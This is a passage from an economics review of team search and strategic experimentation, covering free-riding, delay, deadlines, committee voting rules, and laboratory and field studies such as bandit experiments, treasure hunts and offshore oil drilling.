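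Take a single box that costs c to open. Let S be the expected value of the best reward once it is open, and let δ be the discount factor for one period. A member who opens the box now expects V = δS − c. She would usually prefer to wait if she were sure that her partner would open it at the next chance, but she would open it herself if she were sure that her partner never would. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member therefore opens the box with some probability π when picked.

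A member who waits will find the box still worth V to her next period. She also saves c if chance then picks her partner and the partner opens it, which has probability π/2. She is indifferent between opening and waiting if

V = δ(V + πc/2), so π = 2(1 − δ)V/(δc).

If this exceeds 1, the box is so cheap that she opens it at once.

Suppose δ = 0.9, the box costs 0.5, and it holds 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Then V = 0.4 and π = 0.18, and the pair leaves the box closed for 4.6 periods on average. If the cost were 0.25, the average delay would be 0.7 periods, and at costs below about 0.16 there would be no delay. A better fallback also shortens the delay. If the members already had a reward of 0.7, they would wait 2.1 periods, because neither can collect it without the other's consent and opening the box is the quickest way to collect a reward.

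A manager who wants the reward would give the job to one person, who would open the box at once. The expected reward would then be worth 0.9 to the manager, compared with 0.62 if the pair had the job. But each member expects 0.44 in the pair and only 0.40 alone, because in the pair her partner may pay to open the box. Both would do better still if they tossed a coin to choose which of them opens it immediately. Each would then expect 0.65 before the toss.

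Shorter periods do not remove the delay. As they shrink, π shrinks too, and the average wait approaches c/(2r(S − c)), where r is the discount rate. With the same box and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, this limit is ten years.

### Which boxes the pair opens

Titova finds that, with several boxes, the pair follows the rule that the economist Martin Weitzman derived in 1979 for one searcher. Each box has a reservation value, the fallback at which a lone searcher would be indifferent about opening it. The pair opens boxes in descending order of this value and stops when its best find exceeds the reservation values of all the remaining boxes. The proof borrows the order from the lone searcher's problem, and it can fail in a near-tie between a very cheap box and a costly one. If the pair does follow the rule, the only inefficiency would be the delay before each box. Later boxes are less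 attractive, which lengthens the delay, but the fallback has improved, which shortens it.

However, Titova defines efficient search as what one person would do for her own benefit. A find is worth twice as much to the pair as to one member, so they also stop too early if efficiency is judged by the sum of their payoffs. If the box in the example cost 1.2, neither member would open it for an expected return of 0.9, although opening it would give the pair an expected net gain of 0.6.

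The pair may also open boxes in the wrong order. Suppose one box costs 3 and holds 10 half the time, while another costs 0.5 and holds 6 half the time. Their reservation values are 2.7 and 4.0, so the pair opens the cheaper box first. Counting the benefit to both members raises the values to 5.5 and 4.5, so the more expensive box should come first.

### Postponing work on an uncertain project

Waiting lasts even longer if nobody knows whether the project can succeed. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies n people whose project ends with the first success, which benefits them all equally. The members cannot see each other's effort. As in the simplest bandit model, only a good project can succeed, so they grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success.

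Let the success be worth 1 to each member, and let a unit of effort cost c and succeed at a rate of 1 if the project is good. A member who believes that it is good with probability p can do a small piece of work now or a moment later. By doing it now, she brings a possible success forward, which is worth rp per unit of time. By waiting, she postpones the cost, which is worth rc, and she avoids it altogether if a colleague succeeds first. If each colleague's effort is u, this happens at rate p(n − 1)u. She is indifferent if

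r(p − c) = cp(n − 1)u, so u = r(p − c)/((n − 1)cp).

For a pair with a project known to be good, this gives the same average wait as Titova's model with very short periods.

Suppose that c = 0.5, r = 0.1, and nobody can exert more than one unit of effort per unit of time. A lone worker who starts at a belief of 0.75 works full-time for 1.10 units of time and gives up at 0.5, where her expected gain no longer covers her cost. In a pair, effort develops as follows if no success comes:

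| Belief that the project is good | Effort of each member | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.033 | 6.9 |
| 0.51 | 0.004 | 19.5 |

The pair never stops working completely, and over unlimited time it puts in the same total effort as the lone worker, so it also misses a third of good projects. Two people working full-time until the efficient cut-off of 0.25 would miss only a ninth and would finish within 1.10 units of time. Each would expect a payoff of 0.35, compared with 0.21 in equilibrium and 0.11 alone.

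Adding people makes the delay worse. At a belief of 0.75, total effort is 0.13 in a team of two but 0.07 in a team of ten, because each member of the larger team has more colleagues who might succeed before she has to work.

Closer monitoring increases free-riding here. As Hörner and Skrzypacz explain, colleagues who see a member slacking attribute some of the lack of success to her idleness. They therefore stay more optimistic about the project and later work harder than they would have, which makes slacking more attractive. If the news that might arrive is bad, visible effort instead reduces free-riding.

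### What a deadline does

A team member postpones work because she can always do it later. A deadline removes that option. Just before the deadline, nobody can count on a colleague to succeed in the time left, so each member works full-time if she still thinks the effort is worthwhile.

In the example, the pair works full-time from the start if the deadline is at most about 0.30 time units away. The chance of success within that time is 34 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without a deadline. With a later deadline, the members start slowly and work full-time only towards the end.

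But even the best deadline, 0.30, raises each member's expected payoff only from 0.209 to 0.213, because they have to abandon the project while they still believe it is good with probability 0.62. At that point both would like to extend the deadline, and if they expect an extension, they have no reason to hurry. Wu's division of the reward, which gives the full value of 2 to whoever succeeds and nothing to the other, would help far more, because both would work full-time down to the efficient cut-off.

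Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, add a second source of delay. Each of their two partners can succeed privately and can implement the project at any time, and a second success adds less value than the first. Far from the deadline, both work little, and whoever succeeds ends the project at once. Near the deadline, both work hard, but a partner who succeeds hides it so that the other keeps working. The best deadline allows enough time for useful work but avoids needless waiting. With that deadline, the partners are better off when successes are private than when they are public, because the stronger incentive to work outweighs the delay.

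*Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* (Georgiadis, 2017) studies projects that need a known amount of work, where members receive a reward once their combined effort reaches that total. Progress encourages everyone, so each member works relatively more in the early stages to get the others to work later. Efficient effort would grow at the discount rate, but a pair's effort grows only two-thirds as fast. A short deadline makes members work harder without correcting this imbalance, so they may do too much early on and too little at the end. If they agree not to check progress before the deadline, nobody can influence the others by working early, and a deadline set at the efficient completion time can then restore efficiency.

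Teams can rush before a deadline even when no one is free-riding. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) considers members who don't know how much effort success requires and whose costs rise with the square of their effort. A given amount of work therefore costs them least when they spread it evenly over the time left. As time passes without success, they have less time to spread the work over, so they speed up. This happens even if they follow the plan that is best for the whole team.

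### When a good result ends the search

When results are independent, the search ends after a good draw, whereas on a Brownian path it ends after a fall. Cetemen and colleagues outline the independent case for two members who share draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to their combined intensity. Each member leaves once the best draw reaches her threshold.

Suppose both members search at a fixed intensity of 1, one at a cost of 0.3 per draw and the other at 0.01. Alone, the high-cost member would accept any draw above 0.22. In the pair, the draws vary twice as much at the same cost to her, so she accepts only draws above 1.34 and expects to search for four periods instead of 2.4. Encouragement therefore occurs here too, but it makes her more demanding instead of more tolerant of setbacks.

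Searching alone, the low-cost member would accept only a draw of at least 1.94. A draw between 1.34 and 1.94 makes the high-cost member leave while her partner continues, and a higher draw makes both leave. When the first draw above 1.34 arrives, they leave together about two-thirds of the time.

### Letting a vote end the search

In the models so far, each member has been free to leave, or both have wanted to stop at the same point. A hiring committee or a couple looking for a flat has to make one choice for everyone, and its members may disagree. Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007), in *Search by Committee*, model N people who see one option per period. Members value each option differently, and their values are independent. If at least M members vote for the option, the search ends. Otherwise the option is gone for good. Nobody exerts effort, so the only downside of searching longer is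 delay.

A member's vote matters only when the others are split so that hers decides. She then compares the current option with further search. Further search is worth less to her than to a lone searcher because the others may later accept something she dislikes or reject something she likes. She therefore votes for some options that she would have turned down if she were searching alone.

Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lone searcher with a threshold of z rejects the next option with probability z, and this gains her z/2 on average compared with accepting it. An average option is worth 1/2, so her threshold satisfies

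z = δ(1 + z²)/2.

In a committee of two where one vote is enough, both must dislike an option to reject it, which has probability z². The condition becomes

z = δ(1 + z³)/2.

At δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.63 for the lone searcher and 0.51 for each committee member. If both members must agree, each can block options she dislikes but often loses ones she likes, and her threshold is again about 0.51.

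For five members at the same δ, the results are:

| Votes needed | Lowest value a member votes for | Options seen on average | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 8.5 | 0.39 |
| One person alone | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.70 |

A simple majority works best here, but it is only slightly better than taking the first option, which is worth 0.50 on average. Requiring unanimity is much worse. The members are so eager to finish that they each accept anything above 0.35, yet they still need more than eight attempts to agree.

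Lower standards therefore do not always shorten the search. Each member is readier to stop, but the committee stops only when enough members are satisfied at once. Albrecht and colleagues show that, unless the rule is unanimity, a committee stops sooner than one person if its members are impatient enough or patient enough. Impatient members accept almost anything, so an option easily gets enough votes. A very patient person searching alone holds out for something close to perfect, but very patient committee members settle for less because each knows that the others may outvote her.

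A committee that needs four votes out of five stops sooner than a lone searcher only if its members are so patient that a period's delay lowers a payoff's value by less than about 0.002 per cent. At δ = 0.8 it sees 2.6 options on average, compared with two for a lone searcher, and at δ = 0.99 it sees 15, compared with 7.6. For δ = 0.8, the 2007 paper gives a threshold of 0.39 instead of 0.37, because its formula for the average payoff overstates how often all five members agree. The proof that members are less demanding than a lone searcher does not use this formula, and the published version, *Search by committee* (Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman, 2010), keeps that conclusion.

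Disagreement can prolong a joint search even when there is a deadline. Kamada and Muto (2011), in *Multi-Agent Search with Deadline*, give the example of a husband and wife who must find a flat by 1 September. Even if offers came almost continuously, the couple's search would still take some time on average, and it would take longer with more people involved, partly because their preferences differ.

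Requiring more votes protects members from options they dislike, but makes them wait longer. Albrecht and colleagues find that the best number of votes rises with members' patience, until unanimity is best. If values are evenly spread, unanimity is best for two members when waiting one period reduces the payoff by less than a ninth, and for five members only when it reduces the payoff by less than about 0.004 per cent.

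A wider spread of values can also hurt committee members when it would help a lone searcher. Albrecht and colleagues consider two members who must agree and for whom δ = 0.65. If values are spread evenly from 1 to 3, each member's threshold is 1.25. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 3.5, the threshold falls to 1.22, and each member's expected payoff falls too. A lone searcher's threshold would rise from 1.32 to 1.38, because she can accept any of the better options and reject the worse ones, whereas a committee member gets a better option only if her colleague also accepts it.

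## What experiments and field data show

People who share their results learn faster than people who search alone, so they have reason to give up sooner even if nobody is free-riding. Lower effort in groups is therefore weak evidence of free-riding unless a study compares people who hold the same beliefs about their prospects.

### Free-riding when everyone sees the results

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, recreated the bandit model in which one success proves that a project is good. Their 100 participants at a university in Sydney each played six games in groups of two or three. At every moment, a participant chose between a safe option that paid 10 points per second and a risky one that was good with probability 1/2. A good risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one never paid. A game could end at any time and was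 expected to last two minutes.

In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everybody or bad for everybody. In the control groups, it was randomly good or bad for each member independently, so members could learn nothing about their own option from their colleagues' results. Members of all groups saw each other's choices and payoffs, so the comparison separates the effect of useful information from the effect of having company.

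Members of pairs with a common project used the risky option 59 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in the control groups. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that players who experimented full-time down to the solo cut-off would have averaged 61 per cent in the pairs and 82 per cent in the control groups, so faster learning alone could explain the whole gap.

The better test uses beliefs between 0.23, the solo cut-off in this experiment, and 0.34. In this range, a lone player should experiment, but in any Markov equilibrium at least one member of a pair leaves the experimenting to the other. Members of pairs with a common project experimented 51 per cent of the time in this range, compared with 78 per cent for those in the control groups. The figures for groups of three were almost identical.

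This is good evidence that people experiment less when they can learn from others, but weaker evidence that they do so strategically, because a general habit of letting others go first would explain much of the same behaviour. Participants also held back when the risky option was promising enough to be the best choice whatever their colleagues did. In those cases, members of pairs used it 68 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent, and members of groups of three 63 per cent instead of 93 per cent. The gap was significantly wider in the free-riding range for pairs, but not for groups of three.

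Participants also had little money at stake. A member of a pair could expect to earn about 16 points (16 Australian cents) more from efficient play than from the best equilibrium.

The pairs seem to have taken turns, as in some of the equilibria that Keller and colleagues describe. Before the first success, exactly one member was experimenting 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control groups. If each member had experimented independently 59 per cent of the time, the figure would have been 48 per cent.

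Despite the free-riding, participants earned more when they had a common project. Pairs averaged 1,236 points with a common project and 1,031 without one, though this difference is only marginally significant. Groups of three averaged 1,420 points with a common project and 981 without one.

Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect. At beliefs below the solo cut-off, members with a common project experimented less than those in the control groups. However, theory predicts no such effect when a single success is conclusive, so the result is weak evidence about settings where successes are inconclusive. More surprisingly, the control participants still used the risky option about 70 per cent of the time at beliefs where they should have stopped.

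*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reports that groups studied by Kwon (2020) kept experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs than theory predicts. This looks like encouragement, but people may also continue for too long on their own, so only a comparison with lone players can establish it.

### Who should go first?

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) removed the problem of coordinating turns. Two players choose twice between a risky option and a safe payment, and both know whose safe payment is larger. The game ends after the second choice, so neither player can experiment to get the other to experiment later. Any strategic effect must therefore come from free-riding.

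Suppose that the risky option gives one draw, which pays 1 if it succeeds, and that every probability of success is equally likely at the outset. If the partner takes the safe payment, a player should try the risky option as long as her own safe payment is below 0.56. If the partner tries it, she should do so only if her safe payment is below 0.50, because she will see a result anyway. Between these values, she should experiment only if her partner doesn't. (The working paper's formula for two draws treats them as tosses of a fair coin, which would lower the second limit to 0.48.)

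When only one player took the risk in the first round, it was the predicted player at least 96 per cent of the time. Players were less good at judging how much to experiment. They free-rode less than predicted when free-riding was the best response, and more than predicted when the best response was to experiment.

*Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016) reports a bias towards too little experimentation, alongside a significant strategic effect. It estimates that the shortfall is partly due to mistakes. People who play alone make similar mistakes. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an experiment by Hudja and Woods (2020) in which lone players explored less than they should have. Free-riding therefore cannot explain all of the missing experimentation in a group.

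### When a colleague's failure is good news

In the bandit models, a failure makes everyone more pessimistic. But when people are looking for something that certainly exists, a failure leaves fewer places to look, so the next attempt is more promising. von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, used this kind of search to measure encouragement. Their 430 participants in Denmark, Finland and Norway made 13,760 decisions.

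Two players take turns deciding whether to open one of four chests. Opening a chest costs the first player 300 points and the second 200. In the exploration game, one chest holds a treasure, and both players receive its full value if either finds it. In a comparison game, each chest holds a quarter of that value, which again goes to both players. Opening the first chest is worth the same on average in both games, but it changes the next player's prospects only in the exploration game.

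If the treasure is worth 700 and the first player does nothing, a chest is worth 700/4 = 175 to the second player, less than her cost of 200. If the first player opens a chest and finds nothing, each of the other three is worth 233, so the second player should open one. By opening a chest, the first player therefore gets two chances at the treasure but pays for only one. Together they are worth 350 to her, more than her cost of 300.

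With a treasure of 1,000, the second player should open a chest in any case, so the first should leave the work to her. If both players were selfish and made no mistakes, the first would open a chest when the treasure is worth 700 or 1,400, but not when it is worth 500 or 1,000.

The estimates by von Essen and colleagues imply that the second player opened a chest with these frequencies:

| Treasure | Comparison game, first player did not open | Comparison game, first player opened | Exploration game, first player did not open | Exploration game, first player found nothing | Increase due to learning |
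|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 17% | 39% | 69% | 23 points |
| 700 | 7% | 32% | 41% | 89% | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 70% | 83% | 62% | 94% | 19 points |
| 1,400 | 86% | 84% | 69% | 92% | 25 points |

In the comparison game, the second player learns nothing new about the chests from the first player's choice. If that choice still affects her decision, she must care about what her partner did or earned. With a treasure of 700, this concern raises her contribution rate by 25 percentage points. In the exploration game, the first player's effort raises the rate by 48 points. Von Essen and colleagues attribute the 23-point difference to learning.

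Participants who cared less about others responded no less to what they had learned. In a survey before the experiment, some made mostly selfish choices and others more generous ones. With a treasure of 700, a partner's contribution in the comparison game raised contributions by 13 points among the selfish and 28 points among the generous. The effect of learning was 39 points among the selfish and 19 points among the generous.

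But encouragement occurred with all four treasures, although it was predicted only for the treasure of 700. First players also opened chests more often as the treasure grew, with no dip at 1,000. Von Essen and colleagues therefore turned to a model they had not planned in advance, in which players sometimes make mistakes, especially ones that reduce their payoff only slightly, and care about how their payoff compares with their partner's. The values they chose for the model describe a player who dislikes being behind but doesn't care about her partner when she is ahead, although the survey suggests that most participants were generous. The model fits the choices well but doesn't establish what motivated the players.

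The experiment shows that one person's exploration encourages another's, but not that people explore for that purpose. First players opened a chest about 66 per cent of the time in the exploration game and 32 per cent in the comparison game. They may have hoped to encourage their partners, but they may also have liked the gamble or found its value hard to work out. Those other reasons may also explain the choices of second players whose partners had done nothing. With the two smaller treasures, these players opened chests about 30 percentage points more often in the exploration game, even though they had nobody left to encourage and a chest was worth the same to them on average in both games.

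The payment scheme was unusual because only the top scorers in each session won a prize for their points, but the difference between the games was similar in a follow-up in which 54 participants earned money for every point.

The encouragement here also differs from that in Cetemen and colleagues' search model. The second player continues because a failure has raised her chance of success from 1/4 to 1/3, not because her partner shares the cost of continuing.

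### Shared rewards and visible effort

The teams in Brütt's experiment are closer to working teams because their members share the reward and choose how hard to work. The experiment uses a two-stage version of Bonatti and Hörner's model, in which team members put off effort. In 2020, 384 students played 30 rounds online, with a new partner in each round.

A project is good with probability 1/2. In each stage, each partner chooses an effort between 0 and 100 per cent, and a good project succeeds with a probability equal to their average effort. A success pays each partner €13. Effort e costs the partner who exerts it 2e² euros, so full effort in one stage costs €2. If the project does not succeed in the first stage, the partners choose again.

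In some teams, each member saw how hard the other had worked in the first stage. As in the original model, this should make them work less, because a member who sees her partner hold back stays more optimistic after a failure. In other teams the partners had separate projects, so one partner's failure carried no information about the other's project.

| Team | First-stage effort: predicted | First-stage effort: observed | Second-stage effort: predicted | Second-stage effort: observed |
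|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project, effort hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Joint project, effort visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Separate projects, effort hidden | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate projects, effort visible | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |

Participants with a joint project worked far harder in the first stage than predicted. They also worked harder when their partner could see them, the opposite of the prediction, although this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

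Participants did not hold back their effort, even though they expected it to influence their partners. When a partner's visible effort was 10 points higher, participants put the probability that the project was good 1.6 points lower after a failure. They expected their own effort to have a similar effect on their partner's beliefs, and they expected a more pessimistic partner to work less.

Brütt suggests that people lead by example and that visible effort helps a group establish a norm of hard work. Effort varied less within groups when it was visible, and participants who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to work harder later. The experiment did not measure norms directly. Short-sightedness probably also contributed, since a participant who ignored the second stage completely would choose an effort of 81 per cent in the first.

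Brütt's conclusion that teams largely overcome free-riding holds only for the first stage. Participants worked more than predicted in that stage but much less than predicted in the second, and the two deviations almost cancel out. With a joint project and visible effort, a team that chose the average observed efforts would complete a good project 79 per cent of the time, the same as in equilibrium. Each member would expect €4.02, compared with €4.01 in equilibrium. With hidden effort, each would expect €3.92, compared with €4.06 in equilibrium.

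They could have earned more. Brütt treats full effort in the first stage as efficient, which gives each member €4.50. But by the same payoff formula, each member expects €4.63 if both start at 25 per cent effort and go to full effort after a failure, because they often avoid the cost of full effort.

The results therefore count against the prediction that team members postpone their work, at least when they have only two chances to do it. They don't show that teams search as much as they should.

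### Protecting the first discovery

If a discovery makes further finds nearby easier, the discoverer may want to keep others away from it. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) examined such protection in a treasure hunt with 154 participants. Of these, 34 played alone and 120 played in groups of four, with 15 groups under each of two rules.

The players search a board of hexagons, of which 5 per cent hide treasures in tight clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster is worth 320 points and the other two are worth 80 each. In every round, each player learns her own cost of searching, between 5 and 35 points, and decides whether to search. Everyone sees where others have found treasure, but not where they have searched and found nothing. Anyone may search the hexagons around a first treasure unless the game has protection, in which case only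 its finder may.

Players keep what they find, so they are competing rather than searching as a team. Without protection, they can free-ride on a first discovery, but they can also take treasures that someone else would have found.

Protection makes a first discovery more valuable to the finder. Lampert and colleagues calculate that it should raise the highest cost at which a player looks for a new cluster by about a fifth, from 17.6 to 21. It should also slightly reduce follow-on search, because the finder no longer has to hurry.

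Players searched for new clusters in 60 per cent of rounds with protection and 53 per cent without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues attribute the weak response to people giving too little weight to rare events, since only one attempt in twenty finds a first treasure. But the observed relative increase, 13 per cent, is more than half the predicted increase, and 15 groups per rule are too few to distinguish the two.

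They also varied the value of the first treasure for people playing alone and found no significant difference between 320 and 260 points. This is also a weak test, because the change lowers the expected reward of an attempt from 16 to 13 points, which should move the highest acceptable cost by only about 1.5 points.

The effect on follow-on search is clearer. Players searched around a new discovery in 90 per cent of rounds without protection and 78 per cent with it (another passage gives 72 per cent). When searching cost more than 15 points, protection reduced the rate by 17 percentage points.

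Players searched more without protection, but less efficiently. They needed 8.4 searches per treasure, compared with about 7 with protection, because they often dug in the same place or competed for the last treasures in a cluster. In this experiment, the main benefit of protection was to spread people out. Lampert and colleagues suggest that sharing information about failures might also do this, without keeping anyone away from a discovery.

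Players also searched more right after someone else found a treasure, even when protection prevented them from using it. This resembles encouragement but does not require a strategic motive. Players had not been told how common treasures were, so another player's success could make them more hopeful about their own chances.

### Do people understand related options?

The search model of Cetemen and colleagues assumes that people know neighbouring options have similar values and use this to decide when to stop. *Space Exploration* (Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov, 2026) tested whether individuals can do this. Its 2,497 online participants faced a row of 100 positions, each hiding a prize of up to a dollar. They paid 5 cents for each prize they revealed, and could stop at any time and keep the best one found.

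The researchers told one group of participants that neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents, a second that they differed by at most 5 cents, and a third nothing about how prizes were related. Participants could reveal positions in any order, whereas the searcher in Cetemen and colleagues' model has to continue from where she is.

When neighbouring prizes were similar, participants moved an average of 34 positions away after a prize below 20 cents, but only 3 positions after one above 80 cents. Participants responded more strongly when neighbouring prizes were more closely related. Those who knew that prizes rose to a single peak and then fell closed in on the peak in 93 per cent of the relevant tasks by turning back whenever a prize was lower than the previous one.

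Malladi and colleagues also looked for obvious mistakes, meaning searches in places where no prize could beat the best one found so far. Only 3.7 per cent of searches were such mistakes, less than a third of the rate that random choice would have produced. More than half of the participants never made one.

People saw some patterns that weren't there. Those who knew of no relationship between neighbours still moved slightly farther after low prizes than after high ones, although the last prize gave no information about where to look next.

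Participants were more likely to stop when the best prize they had found was high. In one version, they knew that at least one position held a full dollar, and they held out for a higher prize as they narrowed down where it could be. Only 14 per cent of these searches ended with a return to an earlier find, whereas every search in the Brownian model ends that way. These participants could leave a poor area and try somewhere else, so the difference is not evidence against the model.

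The experiment therefore supports the assumption that people can reason about related options. It doesn't test the drawdown rule, and it provides no evidence on search intensity or free-riding, because every search cost the same and everyone worked alone.

### Oil companies and farmers

Most field studies cover people or companies that learn from each other but keep their own profits. They can therefore measure free-riding on information, but not the sharing of profits from a find.

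Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico. A company with a lease near another company's can wait to see whether its neighbour strikes oil, but it loses the lease if it waits too long. Drilling slowed after the first year of the leases and picked up again shortly before they expired. Hendricks and Porter found that models in which companies act independently fit the timing of drilling better than models in which they coordinate.

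This pattern resembles the rush before a deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model. The resemblance alone is not conclusive, because a company without neighbours may also delay an expensive well until it has to decide.

In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson estimates a model of companies that decide whether to drill in the North Sea now or free-ride by waiting for their neighbours' results. He calculates that if they had no incentive to wait for each other, exploration would happen about a year earlier and the industry's surplus would be about 30 per cent higher.

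Keeping results secret gives companies a reason to drill for themselves, but it also leads them to repeat each other's mistakes and learn more slowly. Hodgson finds that sharing all results would bring a large further gain if companies could be made to drill without waiting. Lampert and colleagues found a similar conflict in the laboratory, where protection reduced duplication but also discouraged people from building on a discovery. Hodgson's figures depend on his model of what companies know and expect, because nobody can observe how they would have drilled without neighbours.

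Foster and Rosenzweig, in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), studied Indian farmers adopting new high-yielding seeds during the Green Revolution. Farmers earned more from the seeds when they or their neighbours had used them before. But when deciding whether to plant them, farmers did not fully take into account how much the rest of the village would learn. This is the information externality of the bandit models, although the farmers were mainly learning how to grow the seeds, not just whether they were any good.

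### The missing test

No experiment or field study appears to have tested the Brownian team model directly, with members who choose both how intensely to search and when to stop. Malladi and colleagues note that the earlier search experiments they review all used options with unrelated payoffs. The laboratory studies each contain some of the necessary features:

| Study | Shared reward | Neighbouring options related | Choice of intensity | Free choice of when to stop |
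|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoelzemann and Klein | No | No | On or off | Yes |
| Boyce and colleagues | No | No | On or off | Two rounds only |
| von Essen and colleagues | Yes | No | On or off | One turn each |
| Brütt | Yes | No | Yes | Two stages only |
| Lampert and colleagues | No | Yes | On or off | Fixed number of rounds |
| Malladi and colleagues | One searcher | Yes | No | Yes |

The central predictions therefore remain untested. Nobody has checked whether team members keep a steady pace through good and bad results, tolerate larger falls than they would alone, speed up when a colleague leaves, or exit in waves.

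A laboratory test would be fairly simple. Participants could watch a random path on a screen, set their own speed at a known cost, and stop whenever they liked, first alone and then in pairs. Finds vary widely between searches, but the experimenter would see each person's speed and how far the path had fallen when they stopped every time, so the test would need far fewer searches than one based on payoffs.

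It could also separate the reasons for any difference. If the partner were a computer that played at a fixed speed and never left, a participant should still accept larger falls than she would alone. If she did so only with a human partner, a wish to set an example or not to let the partner down would be a more likely explanation.

Experiments with pairs of people would also show whether identical partners stop searching too early because each expects the other to leave, and whether talking beforehand prevents this.
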